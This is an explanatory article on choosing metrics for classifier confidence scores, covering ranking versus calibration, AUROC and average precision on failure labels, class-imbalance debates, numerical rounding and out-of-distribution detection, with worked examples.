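# Choosing metrics for confidence scores: ranking, calibration and the task

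## Confidence scores, the tasks they serve and the difference between ranking and calibration

In machine learning, a confidence score is a number that indicates how likely a prediction is to be correct. Image classifiers, diagnostic systems and language models can all supply one. People use these scores to send doubtful cases to a human, withhold an answer, catch inputs unlike anything in the training data, or tell a user how far to trust a result. These uses require different things of a score, and researchers have built different metrics for them. Much of the trouble in choosing a metric comes from confusing ranking with calibration, although a score can have either property without the other. Scores rank predictions well when correct predictions get higher scores than wrong ones. They are well calibrated when they match how often predictions are correct, so that about 80% of predictions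 with a score of 0.8 are correct.

### From class probabilities to the failure label

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one class from a fixed list. A neural network usually does this by first computing a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into class probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. For example, if a photograph's logits for cat, fox and dog are 2, 1 and 0, the class probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier picks cat.

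Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Only the predicted class counts, not its confidence score, so a correct "cat" at 0.67 adds as much to accuracy as one at 0.999.

A confidence function g gives each input a real number, with a higher number meaning that the prediction is more likely to be correct. The number need not be a probability. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) count anything as a confidence function if its continuous output aims to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions. The score can also come from outside the classifier, and Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) say in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that metrics should cover this case.

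The standard confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities, which is 0.67 for the photograph above. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a simple baseline for later work to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats it as canonical.

Entropy uses all the class probabilities, not just the largest. It is minus the sum of p · ln p over the classes, and it measures how evenly the probability is spread among them. For the photograph it is about 0.83, on a scale from 0 (everything on one class) to about 1.10 (a third on each class). High entropy means doubt, so its negative can serve as a confidence function.

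A third option is the largest logit, here 2. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the class probabilities but raises the largest logit to 12, so the logit carries information about magnitude that softmax removes. Vaze and colleagues argued in 2022 that this magnitude helps recognise classes absent from training.

The last common type of confidence score uses the network's features, its internal representation of the input, instead of the output layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, taking into account how widely the training features spread in each direction. Its negative is a confidence function, so inputs farther from the training data get lower confidence. Neither this distance nor the largest logit has a natural upper limit of 1, so their values can't be read as percentages.

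Many papers use "uncertainty" as the opposite of confidence, but Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. They define uncertainty as the dispersion of a model's predictive state, which has no ground truth, while confidence concerns whether a particular answer is correct, which can be checked. The distinction matters in practice because a metric has to test the score against something checkable.

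A classifier's confidence score g(x) is judged against the failure label, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. To act on the score, an operator also needs a threshold τ. The system gives its answer when g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise withholds it. A wrong prediction whose score reaches the threshold is called a silent failure, which most of this research is meant to prevent. The failure label depends on the classifier as well as the data, so retraining the network can change the label for the same photograph from 0 to 1.

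### Four research fields and one stated goal

Misclassification detection tests how well a confidence score separates an already trained classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images.

In out-of-distribution detection, the label is instead whether an input resembles the training data. For a model trained on handwritten digits, for example, the score has to separate digits from letters or random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented this problem alongside misclassification detection and used the maximum softmax probability for both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

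Selective classification adds a decision to answer or reject each input, an idea that goes back at least to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) but reduces coverage (the share of inputs answered). In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) treated this trade-off as an optimisation problem in which the user sets a tolerable risk and the method searches for the selection rule that answers as many inputs as possible while keeping the risk within that limit with high probability.

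Predictive uncertainty quantification evaluates the class probabilities themselves, usually with the negative log-likelihood or the Brier score. Its aim is vaguer, because papers in this field tend to describe it as producing "meaningful" confidence values without naming the decision that depends on them.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed that papers from all four fields open with much the same goal. Neural networks may fail silently when real data differ from training data, so a medical or driving system needs some warning that a prediction is likely to be wrong. If that is the goal, methods from all four fields should be compared with one another, but each field kept its own baselines and metrics. Some of the metrics could not be applied to rival methods. The negative log-likelihood, for example, requires probabilities, so it cannot evaluate a distance in feature space. The test data also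 suited the goal badly. Three of the fields tested almost entirely on data like the training data, although the stated concern was failure on different data. Out-of-distribution detection did test on different data, but only on entirely new classes, and it graded scores on whether the input was unfamiliar rather than whether the prediction was wrong.

The separation caused visible problems. Jaeger and colleagues compared one learned confidence method each from misclassification detection, selective classification and out-of-distribution detection. The three had similar designs, but nobody had compared them before. None could beat the maximum softmax probability across a realistic range of conditions, which included corrupted images and unseen subtypes of known classes. The main exception was inputs from entirely new classes, where two other scores, the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance,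 often did better. This evidence covers only image classification and rests on one summary metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues, from the same research group, later criticized that metric and report that a replacement substantially changes the order of methods on five of six datasets. There is still a case for comparing methods from all three fields together, though the exact ranking from the first study may not hold.

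Their first recommendation was that work on confidence scores should state a clearly defined use case and choose an evaluation that directly reflects it. This is a weaker requirement than having everyone use the same metric, and they allowed for exceptions. In anomaly detection, for example, there may be no classifier, in which case it is right to test the scores against an outlier label. They also treated calibration as a separate task.

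Others have since reached the same advice in different ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, in selective prediction, the ordering of inputs is optimal when the loss behind the uncertainty measure matches the loss of the task. The software library *probly* (2026) builds the advice into its design, with separate evaluation protocols for different uses.

The unification itself has met with more resistance. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that most work still treats out-of-distribution detection and failure prediction as separate problems. They agree that the two should be evaluated jointly but doubt that a single score can do both jobs. In one experiment, a training method that pastes patches of one image onto another made a classifier better at flagging out-of-distribution images but less reliable on familiar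 ones. They propose two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the prediction is right. The disagreement is mostly about how to build the system rather than about metrics, and both sides would test the result on the task it has to do.

### What a metric can respond to

A metric for confidence scores can depend on the classifier's accuracy, the ranking of the scores and their calibration. The area under the ROC curve, computed on the failure label, depends only on ranking. Expected calibration error is designed to measure calibration, and the negative log-likelihood combines calibration with ranking.

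Accuracy belongs here even though the confidence function does not choose the class, because many confidence methods change how the classifier trains and therefore which mistakes it makes. A method could cause the classifier to make extra errors that are easy to detect, and so get a better ranking score than a method that never caused those errors.

A milder version of this has happened. ConfidNet trains an additional network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the results. When Jaeger and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, ConfidNet ranked predictions better. It gave a random correct prediction more confidence than a random wrong one 88.9% of the time, against 87.5% for dropout. But the dropout classifier got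 75.5% of the images right and ConfidNet's got 73.3%, so dropout had fewer errors to catch. Neither pair of numbers is enough by itself to determine which system lets fewer errors through, which is what risk-coverage metrics try to measure.

### Ten predictions and four scores

A small example shows that ranking and calibration are independent. A classifier makes ten predictions, eight right and two wrong, and four confidence functions score them. A and B give numbers that look like probabilities. C and D give raw numbers with no fixed scale, like logits or distances, so only their order is meaningful. In the table, R marks a right prediction and W a wrong one.

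| Score | Value for the eight correct | Value for the two wrong | Order, most to least confident | Places of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | all ten tied | none (all tied) |
| B | 0.99 | 0.98 | R R R R R R R R W W | 9 and 10 |
| C | raw | raw | W R R R R R R R R W | 1 and 10 |
| D | raw | raw | R R R R W W R R R R | 5 and 6 |

Score A gives 0.8 to ten predictions, eight of which are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it can't separate the correct predictions from the incorrect ones, because a threshold of 0.8 or lower accepts all ten and a higher threshold rejects all ten.

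Score B ranks the predictions perfectly, since a threshold of 0.985 accepts all eight correct ones and rejects both errors. But its values are misleading as probabilities, because it gives 0.98 to two predictions and neither is correct.

B's defect is easier to repair than A's. A function that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0 would calibrate B on these ten predictions without changing their order. In practice, one would fit such a function on held-out data and hope that it carries over. No function of A's score can rank A's predictions, because all ten have the same score and would get the same output. Ranking them would require new information about the individual cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the general point that recalibration doesn't change the ranking error if it keeps the order of the scores.

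*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that returns slightly more than 0.5 for every positive case and slightly less for every negative one, which is another form of B. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports real measurements that resemble A. It tests probes, small classifiers meant to flag queries on which a language model's stored knowledge conflicts over time. Such conflicts were rare, and the probes' probabilities matched the low base rate closely, with an average gap under 0.02. But a random conflict scored higher than a random non-conflict only 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, where chance gives 50%. The calibration result alone would therefore have suggested that the probes worked.

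Training experiments suggest that good calibration and good ranking don't always occur together, even in ordinary practice. Label smoothing softens the training target, so that the true class gets, say, 0.9 instead of 1. According to *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), it produces calibrated confidence but makes correct and wrong predictions harder to separate. The same paper explains that calibration compares a score with the average accuracy of all the predictions that share it, and such a group can mix easy cases with very hard ones. Calibration in this usual sense is a much weaker condition than requiring each score to equal the true probability of being correct for that individual input, which would also produce a good ranking.

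In early work, Hendrycks and Gimpel called softmax probabilities misleading as direct measures of confidence, partly because wrong predictions got high probabilities, averaging 86% for handwritten digits, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. High confidence on errors does not prove poor calibration, since Score A gives 0.8 to both of its errors and is still calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the digit classifier gave its predictions on random noise an average probability of 91%, which is harder to explain away because noise contains no digit. On ordinary test images, the probabilities still ranked predictions well. A randomly chosen correct prediction outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 97%, 93% and 87% of the time on the three datasets.

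### Which property a use needs

Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough for any use that only sorts or filters. Suppose a clinic can review 20% of cases by hand. It scores a validation set, finds the value that cuts off the lowest fifth, and from then on reviews the cases that score below it. The same procedure works for a limit on errors, such as at most 5% among the accepted cases. Nobody needs to know what the score means as a probability, so B would work as well as a calibrated score that ranks the cases in the same order, and a raw distance could work too.

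Calibration matters when someone interprets the score itself. A doctor who sees 0.98 beside a diagnosis will take it as near certainty. Calibration also matters when the stakes of a decision vary from case to case. If an error would cost 100 and a review costs 10, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. B's score of 0.98 makes the expected loss look like 2, so nobody orders the review, even though the prediction is wrong. A single cutoff chosen on a validation set cannot fix this when the costs change with every case.

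Neither approach is safe when the data change. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a target risk of 15%. The guarantee held on test images similar to the training images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily. Calibration also worsened under corruption, with the average gap between ConfidNet's confidence and its accuracy growing from 0.05 to 0.15. The usual argument that calibrated scores at least give a threshold a stable meaning is therefore weak here.

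Calibration does not apply to scores C and D until someone maps their raw values to probabilities, so we can judge only their order. Neither order is perfect. C places one error last, where any sensible threshold would reject it, and the other first, where no threshold can reject it without rejecting everything else. D places both errors in the middle. Whether C or D ranks better depends on how heavily a metric penalizes an error at the very top of the list, and the common metrics differ in how much they do so.

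## Separating correct from incorrect predictions: AUROC and average precision

AUROC and average precision are the usual measures of ranking. Scores C and D have the same AUROC, but D has the higher average precision when correct predictions are the positive class, and C does when errors are. Both metrics also have an older use unrelated to confidence in a prediction, and papers often use the same names for both uses.

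### Class labels and failure labels

The older use of AUROC tests a classifier against the class labels. For the class "cat", AUROC is the chance that a random cat photograph gets a higher cat probability than a random photograph of something else. With many classes, AUROC is calculated separately for each class. Misclassification detection instead tests the confidence score against the failure label. Jaeger and colleagues call this version AUROC_f to distinguish it from the classification metric.

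The two versions can differ on the same outputs. Suppose a medical test gives two sick patients disease probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, and two healthy patients 0.80 and 0.40. Both sick patients rank above both healthy ones, so AUROC on the class labels is 1. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the test wrongly classifies the healthy patient at 0.80 as sick. The maximum class probabilities of the four patients are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 (a 0.40 chance of disease is a 0.60 chance of health). Two of the three correct predictions have higher confidence than the error, so AUROC_f is 0.67. A high AUROC on class labels is therefore not evidence that a classifier's confidence separates its correct predictions from its errors.

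Out-of-distribution detection uses the same area with an outlier label.

### The failure confusion matrix

Both metrics build on four counts at a single threshold, which group predictions by whether the system accepts them and whether they are correct. Jaeger and colleagues treat correct predictions as the positives, although the failure label is 1 for errors, so a true positive is a correct prediction that the system accepts.

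| | Accepted (score at least τ) | Rejected (score below τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | true positive | false negative |
| Wrong prediction | false positive | true negative |

False positives are silent failures, meaning errors that the system accepts. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of correct predictions that the system accepts. The false positive rate is the share of errors that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, so it equals 1 minus the selective risk.

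Here is how C and D do with a strict threshold that accepts four predictions and a lenient one that accepts nine.

| Score and threshold | Accepted | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, top four | 3 right, 1 wrong | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| D, top four | 4 right, 0 wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C, top nine | 8 right, 1 wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0.889 |
| D, top nine | 7 right, 2 wrong | 0.875 | 1 | 0.778 |

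D is better at the strict threshold and C at the lenient one. Any metric that covers all thresholds has to weigh D's advantage against C's.

### AUROC_f as a count of pairs

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from above the highest score to the lowest. In the example, each correct prediction that the threshold passes moves the curve up by 1/8, and each error moves it right by 1/2. A step to the right adds a strip of area, and the height of the strip is the share of correct predictions already passed, which are the ones that outscore this error. The total area is therefore the share of correct predictions that outscore an error, averaged over the errors. Counting pairs gives the same number:

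AUROC_f = (pairs where the correct prediction scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ (number correct × number wrong)

Ties count half because the threshold passes tied predictions together, so the curve moves diagonally and cuts the strip in two.

Eight correct predictions and two errors form 16 pairs. Score A ties every pair, and each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 8/16, or 0.5. Score B orders all 16 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. C and D also get 8/16. Under C, no correct prediction outscores the error in first place, and all eight outscore the error in last place. Under D, four correct predictions outscore each error.

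A score with an AUROC_f of 0.5 can still be useful. A is useless, but C is useful for rejecting one very doubtful case and D for accepting a few very safe ones. The ROC curves of C and D cross, and Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, repeat a standard warning against comparing whole areas when that happens. They simulated two classifiers that differed mainly in how well they ordered the highest-scoring cases. The full area did not distinguish the classifiers, but the area up to a false positive rate of 0.1 did. A partial area also distinguishes C from D. Up to a false positive rate of 0.5, D has an area of 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, and C has an area of 0.

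### Average precision in its two forms

The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and average precision summarizes it in one number. It is also called AUPR or AUPRC, for the area under the curve, although it is strictly a sum that approximates the area. Going from the highest score to the lowest, each distinct score value adds its precision multiplied by the increase in sensitivity since the last value. When no scores are tied, average precision is the mean of the precision at each positive case.

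We first treat correct predictions as the positives. C has an error in first place, so its first correct prediction comes second, where the precision is 1/2. The next ones have precisions of 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9, and the mean of all eight, the average precision, is 0.771. D starts with four correct predictions at a precision of 1. Its other four come after both errors, at precisions of 5/7, 6/8, 7/9 and 8/10, so its average precision is 0.880, which is higher than C's.

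When errors are the positives, the list has to run from least to most confident, so the calculation uses the negative of each score. C ranks one error first, where precision is 1, and the other tenth, where precision is 2/10, so its average precision is 0.600. D ranks its errors fifth and sixth, where precision is 1/5 and 2/6, so its average precision is much lower, at 0.267.

| Score | AUROC_f | Average precision, correct as positive | Average precision, errors as positive |
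|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.771 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.267 |

Changing the positive class reverses the comparison because average precision gives extra weight to the start of the list, which holds the most confident predictions when correct predictions are the positive class and the least confident when errors are. AUROC_f is the same either way. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that if S is the score of a random correct prediction and E that of a random error, the chance that S exceeds E equals the chance that −E exceeds −S.

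A paper that reports "AUPR" without naming the positive class therefore omits essential information. Treating correct predictions as positives suits a system that answers only the cases it is most confident about, while treating errors as positives suits a reviewer who checks the most doubtful cases first. Even the suitable form can mislead, because whether C or D is better depends on how many cases the reviewer has time to check. A reviewer with time for one case finds an error with C and none with D, but a reviewer with time for six finds both errors with D and only one with C.

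McDermott and colleagues give the general explanation in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They rewrite both areas as averages over the positive cases. For AUROC, the quantity averaged is the false positive rate at each positive's score:

AUROC = 1 − mean of (false positive rate)

For the precision-recall area, each false positive rate is divided by the share of all cases that score higher, and the mean is multiplied by the share of negatives:

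AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × mean of (false positive rate ÷ share of cases scoring higher)

Few cases score higher than one near the top of the list, so the divisor is small there and a false positive costs more.

They then consider the smallest repair to a ranking, swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount because it corrects one pair. Swapping the first two predictions in C or the sixth and seventh in D adds 1/16, or 0.0625, to AUROC_f. With correct predictions as positives, the swap in C also adds 0.0625 to average precision, but the swap in D adds only 0.015.

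A swap higher in the list usually raises the precision-recall area more. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this always holds, but it can fail when the list starts with a run of errors. For example, if a list has nine errors, then ten correct predictions, then an error and a correct prediction, swapping places 20 and 21 raises average precision more than swapping places 9 and 10.

### The baseline protocol, chance levels and the error rate

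Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for most later work on misclassification detection. They train a classifier, run it on the test set and divide the predictions into correct and wrong. They score each prediction by its maximum softmax probability, then report AUROC_f and both forms of average precision, each beside the value a random detector would get. They chose these metrics because accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when errors are rare. If 2% of predictions are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

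The chance level of AUROC_f is always 0.5. The chance level of average precision is the share of positives, which in the ten-prediction example is 0.8 with correct predictions as positives and 0.2 with errors as positives. Score A gets these values. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses the same convention for any constant score. Random orderings approach these levels only in large test sets. Over all possible orderings of ten predictions, the mean average precision is about 0.84 with correct predictions as positives and 0.37 with errors as positives, so D's 0.267 for errors is below the mean for a random ordering.

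The results from Hendrycks and Gimpel show how much the error rate matters. The first three rows of the table are for image datasets, and the last two are for programs that label each word's part of speech in newspaper text and in tweets. All values are percentages, with chance levels in brackets.

| Test set | Error rate | AUROC_f | Average precision, correct as positive | Average precision, errors as positive |
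|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7 | 97 | 100 (98) | 48 (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 93 | 100 (95) | 43 (5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 96 (79) | 62 (21) |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.7 | 96 | 100 (96) | 51 (3.7) |
| Twitter | 12.6 | 89 | 98 (87) | 53 (13) |

With correct predictions as positives, average precision is close to its maximum on almost every dataset, but a random score would not be far below. On the digits it is 100%, and a random score would get 98%. With errors as positives, the values have more room to differ, but they are hard to compare across datasets. Average precision is then 62% on CIFAR-100 and 48% on the digits, although by AUROC_f the digit classifier's confidence separates right from wrong predictions much better. CIFAR-100 has about twelve times as many errors, so a prediction flagged as an error is more likely to be one.

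Dividing average precision by the chance level would give 28 times chance for the digits and 3 times for CIFAR-100, but these ratios still depend on the base rate. Richardson and colleagues tested this kind of correction in simulations, along with subtracting the chance level and rescaling the range between chance and 1. None of them removed the effect of the base rate, because the size of the effect depends on how good the classifier is.

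### The dispute over class imbalance

Hendrycks and Gimpel included average precision because they considered AUROC "not ideal" when one class is much more common than the other, as correct predictions usually are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* argues the same using simulated classifiers. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance because the false positive rate divides by the number of negatives. When negatives are very common, even many false alarms produce a low rate.

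Suppose a detector catches 80% of a classifier's errors and also flags 10% of its correct predictions. Among 10,000 predictions with a 20% error rate, it flags 1,600 errors and 800 correct predictions, so two thirds of its alarms are real. With a 2% error rate, it flags 160 errors and 980 correct predictions, so only 14% of its alarms are real. The point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, but a reviewer would spend much more of their time on false alarms in the second.

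Two papers from 2024 dispute the conclusion that average precision is therefore the better metric. Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers of different skill on datasets of 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. They argue that imbalance does not inflate AUROC, because AUROC estimates a property of the classifier that holds at any base rate, whereas precision describes performance on one dataset with its particular mix of positives and negatives.

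McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how serious each kind of error is, and also when missing a positive is very serious, because the positives at risk of being missed are those with low scores. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms at the top of the list are serious, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate molecules. To trace how the opposite advice had spread, they searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call the precision-recall area better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and 135 cite only papers that do not make it.

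They also warn that the precision-recall area can be unfair when positives are more common in one group of people than in another, because it can reward improvements in the first group at the expense of the second. Their proof assumes perfect calibration in the group with fewer positives. In simulations with positive rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for the precision-recall area widened the gap between the groups, but results on real datasets were mixed where the two rates were similar. If errors are the positive class, the metric could reward a confidence score for getting better at catching mistakes in the group where the classifier errs most often, and hide a lack of progress elsewhere.

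The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) states both their points, that AUROC favours neither class and that it does not reflect absolute error counts. Someone planning a review team needs those counts, and should look at precision at the error rate expected in use. When someone compares several confidence functions on one classifier and one test set, the error rate is the same for all of them, so the base rate cannot distort the comparison. The choice of metric then depends only on which end of the list matters. Across datasets, AUROC_f is safer than average precision, but not fully safe. A change in the base rate leaves it constant if the scores within each class keep the same distribution, but a more accurate classifier may have eliminated the easy errors, which would change that distribution.

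### When the confidence method changes the classifier

A confidence method that alters the classifier's training also alters the failure labels, so different methods can be scored against different labels. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears and three confidence methods. The first method makes the classifier less accurate. The second changes which images it gets wrong but not how many. The third leaves its predictions unchanged. All three give the same confidence scores to the same images, yet their AUROC_f values are very different, and the first method gets the best one despite causing extra failures.

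For example, suppose a new method gives the same ten scores as score D, but its training makes the classifier get the two least confident predictions wrong as well. The order changes from R R R R W W R R R R to R R R R W W R R W W, and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

| | Accuracy | AUROC_f | Average precision, correct as positive | Average precision, errors as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, original classifier | 80% | 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.267 |
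| D, two extra errors | 60% | 0.833 | 0.911 | 0.817 |

All three ranking metrics improve, and average precision for errors triples, but the new system is not better at any threshold. The two original errors stay in the same positions, so the system accepts at least as many errors as before at every threshold, and two more if it accepts everything. In the extreme case, a classifier with only one correct prediction out of ten would score a perfect 1 on all three metrics if that prediction had the highest confidence.

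According to Jaeger and colleagues, average precision for errors is typically highest at the beginning of training, when the classifier still fails often. Using it to decide when to stop training would therefore tend to select a bad classifier.

Published comparisons do mix classifiers in this way. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) trains a network with an extra loss that compares pairs of training images. The loss penalizes the network unless it gives sufficiently higher confidence to the image it has classified correctly more often during training. On CIFAR-10, with a network called VGG-16, average precision for errors rose from 44.2% with ordinary training to 46.8%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.8%, so the gain can't be explained by the new network making many more easy errors. Still, the two networks may fail on different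 images, and the new method's average precision had a standard deviation of 1.75 points over five runs. The paper reports accuracy and risk-coverage areas in the same table, so readers can check for the problem. ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout are harder to compare, because one ranks better and the other is more accurate.

The comparison is fair when the classifier is frozen, so that every confidence function scores the same predictions. The maximum softmax probability, the entropy, the largest logit and a distance in feature space can all be computed from one trained network without changing its predictions. Monte Carlo dropout averages many runs, which can change the predicted class, and therefore which predictions are errors, even without retraining. One remedy is to keep the prediction from the ordinary run and use dropout only for the confidence score. If a method's main purpose is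 to improve training, accuracy should be reported alongside AUROC_f, and a joint metric is needed when the two rank methods differently.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* found that many popular methods for calibration and out-of-distribution detection make it harder to separate correct from wrong predictions. Some of these methods alter training, which can change which predictions are wrong. But others, such as using the largest logit as the confidence score, only process the outputs of a finished network and leave its predictions the same, so changes in the errors are unlikely to explain every bad result.

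### How rounding destroys a ranking

Limited numerical precision can also damage a ranking. When Jaeger and colleagues stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, the maximum softmax probability ranked predictions much worse. They then found that the standard 32-bit format causes the same problem in very confident networks.

In 32-bit arithmetic, once the largest logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, the softmax probability of the predicted class rounds to exactly 1. A prediction with a gap of 18 and one with a gap of 25 then have the same score, although the model was more confident in the second. If the first is wrong and the second is right, rounding turns a correctly ordered pair into a tie, which AUROC counts as half. Rounding creates these ties only among the most confident predictions, while score A creates them throughout the list.

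The effect was largest for a vision transformer, a type of image network that tends to be accurate and very confident. The table gives results, in percent, for the maximum softmax probability on ordinary test images.

| Classifier and dataset | Rounding rate at 32-bit | AUROC_f at 32-bit | AUROC_f at 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 52.6 | 88.88 | 94.35 |
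| Vision transformer, SVHN | 47.2 | 83.55 | 88.14 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 90.10 | 90.29 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 93.73 | 93.73 |

On CIFAR-10, rounding lowered the transformer's AUROC_f by nine points, and with 16-bit numbers AUROC_f fell to 69.30. Rounding was also common on CIFAR-100 but had little effect on AUROC_f. Ties among correct predictions don't lower AUROC_f, so the loss depends on how many incorrect predictions have rounded scores.

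A method that uses logits or feature distances avoids the softmax and its rounding, so it could appear to beat a 32-bit softmax baseline by several points without ranking predictions any better.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax, which raises the logit gap at which probabilities round to 1 from about 17 to about 37. Converting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help, because the original gap can't be recovered from a probability already rounded to 1. They also suggest temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. A constant above 1 shrinks the gaps and keeps the probabilities away from 1. With more than two classes, however, it can change the order of the predictions, so 64-bit conversion is better for measuring the original score.

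## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs: which label the score is tested against

Out-of-distribution detection tests confidence functions against the outlier label, which is 1 if an input comes from a different source than the training data and 0 if it comes from the same source. Unlike the failure label, the outlier label doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. If the classifier gets an input from the training source wrong, that input is both an inlier and a failure, so giving it high confidence is right under the outlier label but wrong under the failure label.

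### The standard protocol

A typical test uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include birds and trucks, and mixes CIFAR-10 test images with images from other datasets, such as house numbers or textures. Each image's source dataset determines whether it is labeled an inlier or an outlier. AUROC is the chance that a random inlier gets higher confidence than a random outlier.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this into a benchmark that later papers reuse. They removed 1,203 images from one outlier dataset because those images overlapped with CIFAR-10 and would have been wrongly labeled as outliers. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors' settings on the test outliers. The benchmark instead provides separate outliers for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

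The other common metric is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR@95. It measures performance at one threshold instead of across all of them, and lower is better. Its meaning depends on which group is the positive class, and papers differ on this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that 95% of inliers pass, then report the share of outliers that also pass. Zhang and colleagues define outliers as the positives, so their threshold catches 95% of outliers and the metric is the share of inliers flagged by mistake.

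The two versions can give very different results. Suppose 94 of 100 inliers have higher confidence than every outlier, and the other six have lower confidence than every outlier. Accepting 95 inliers means accepting one of those six, and therefore every outlier, so the first version gives 100%. Catching 95% of the outliers wrongly flags only the six low-confidence inliers, so the second version gives 6%. AUROC is 0.94 either way.

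### Covariate shift and new-class shift

A covariate shift changes how the inputs look but not their correct labels, so a blurred photo of a dog is still labelled "dog". Jaeger and colleagues divide covariate shifts into image corruptions, such as noise and blur, and sub-class shifts, such as tissue slides from another hospital or dog breeds absent from training. A new-class shift brings in objects that belong to none of the training classes, so every class the classifier can predict for them is wrong.

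Researchers also divide new classes into near and far. Near outliers resemble the training images (a meerkat shown to a classifier of apes and bears), while far outliers come from a different context (a house number). Studies draw the boundary differently. Jaeger and colleagues count Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, as far from CIFAR-100, while Zhang and colleagues count it as near. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues classified each outlier dataset by how hard it was to detect, so near outliers are harder there partly by definition. For CIFAR-100, they divided the datasets by content, and the maximum softmax probability detects near outliers slightly better than far ones (an AUROC of 80.3% compared with 77.8%).

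### Where the two labels disagree

Suppose a classifier that tells cats from dogs gets 100 photographs. Seventy are inliers. The other thirty count as outliers and include badly blurred cats and dogs as well as some aeroplanes.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier | 60 (both labels: keep) | 10 (outlier label: keep; failure label: reject) |
| Outlier | 20 (outlier label: reject; failure label: keep) | 10 (both labels: reject) |

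Score E gives 0.9 to every inlier and 0.1 to every outlier. Score F gives 0.9 to every correct prediction and 0.1 to every wrong one.

| Score | AUROC, outlier label | AUROC_f | Accepted at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.625 | 60 right, 10 wrong |
| F | 0.595 | 1 | 80 right, 0 wrong |

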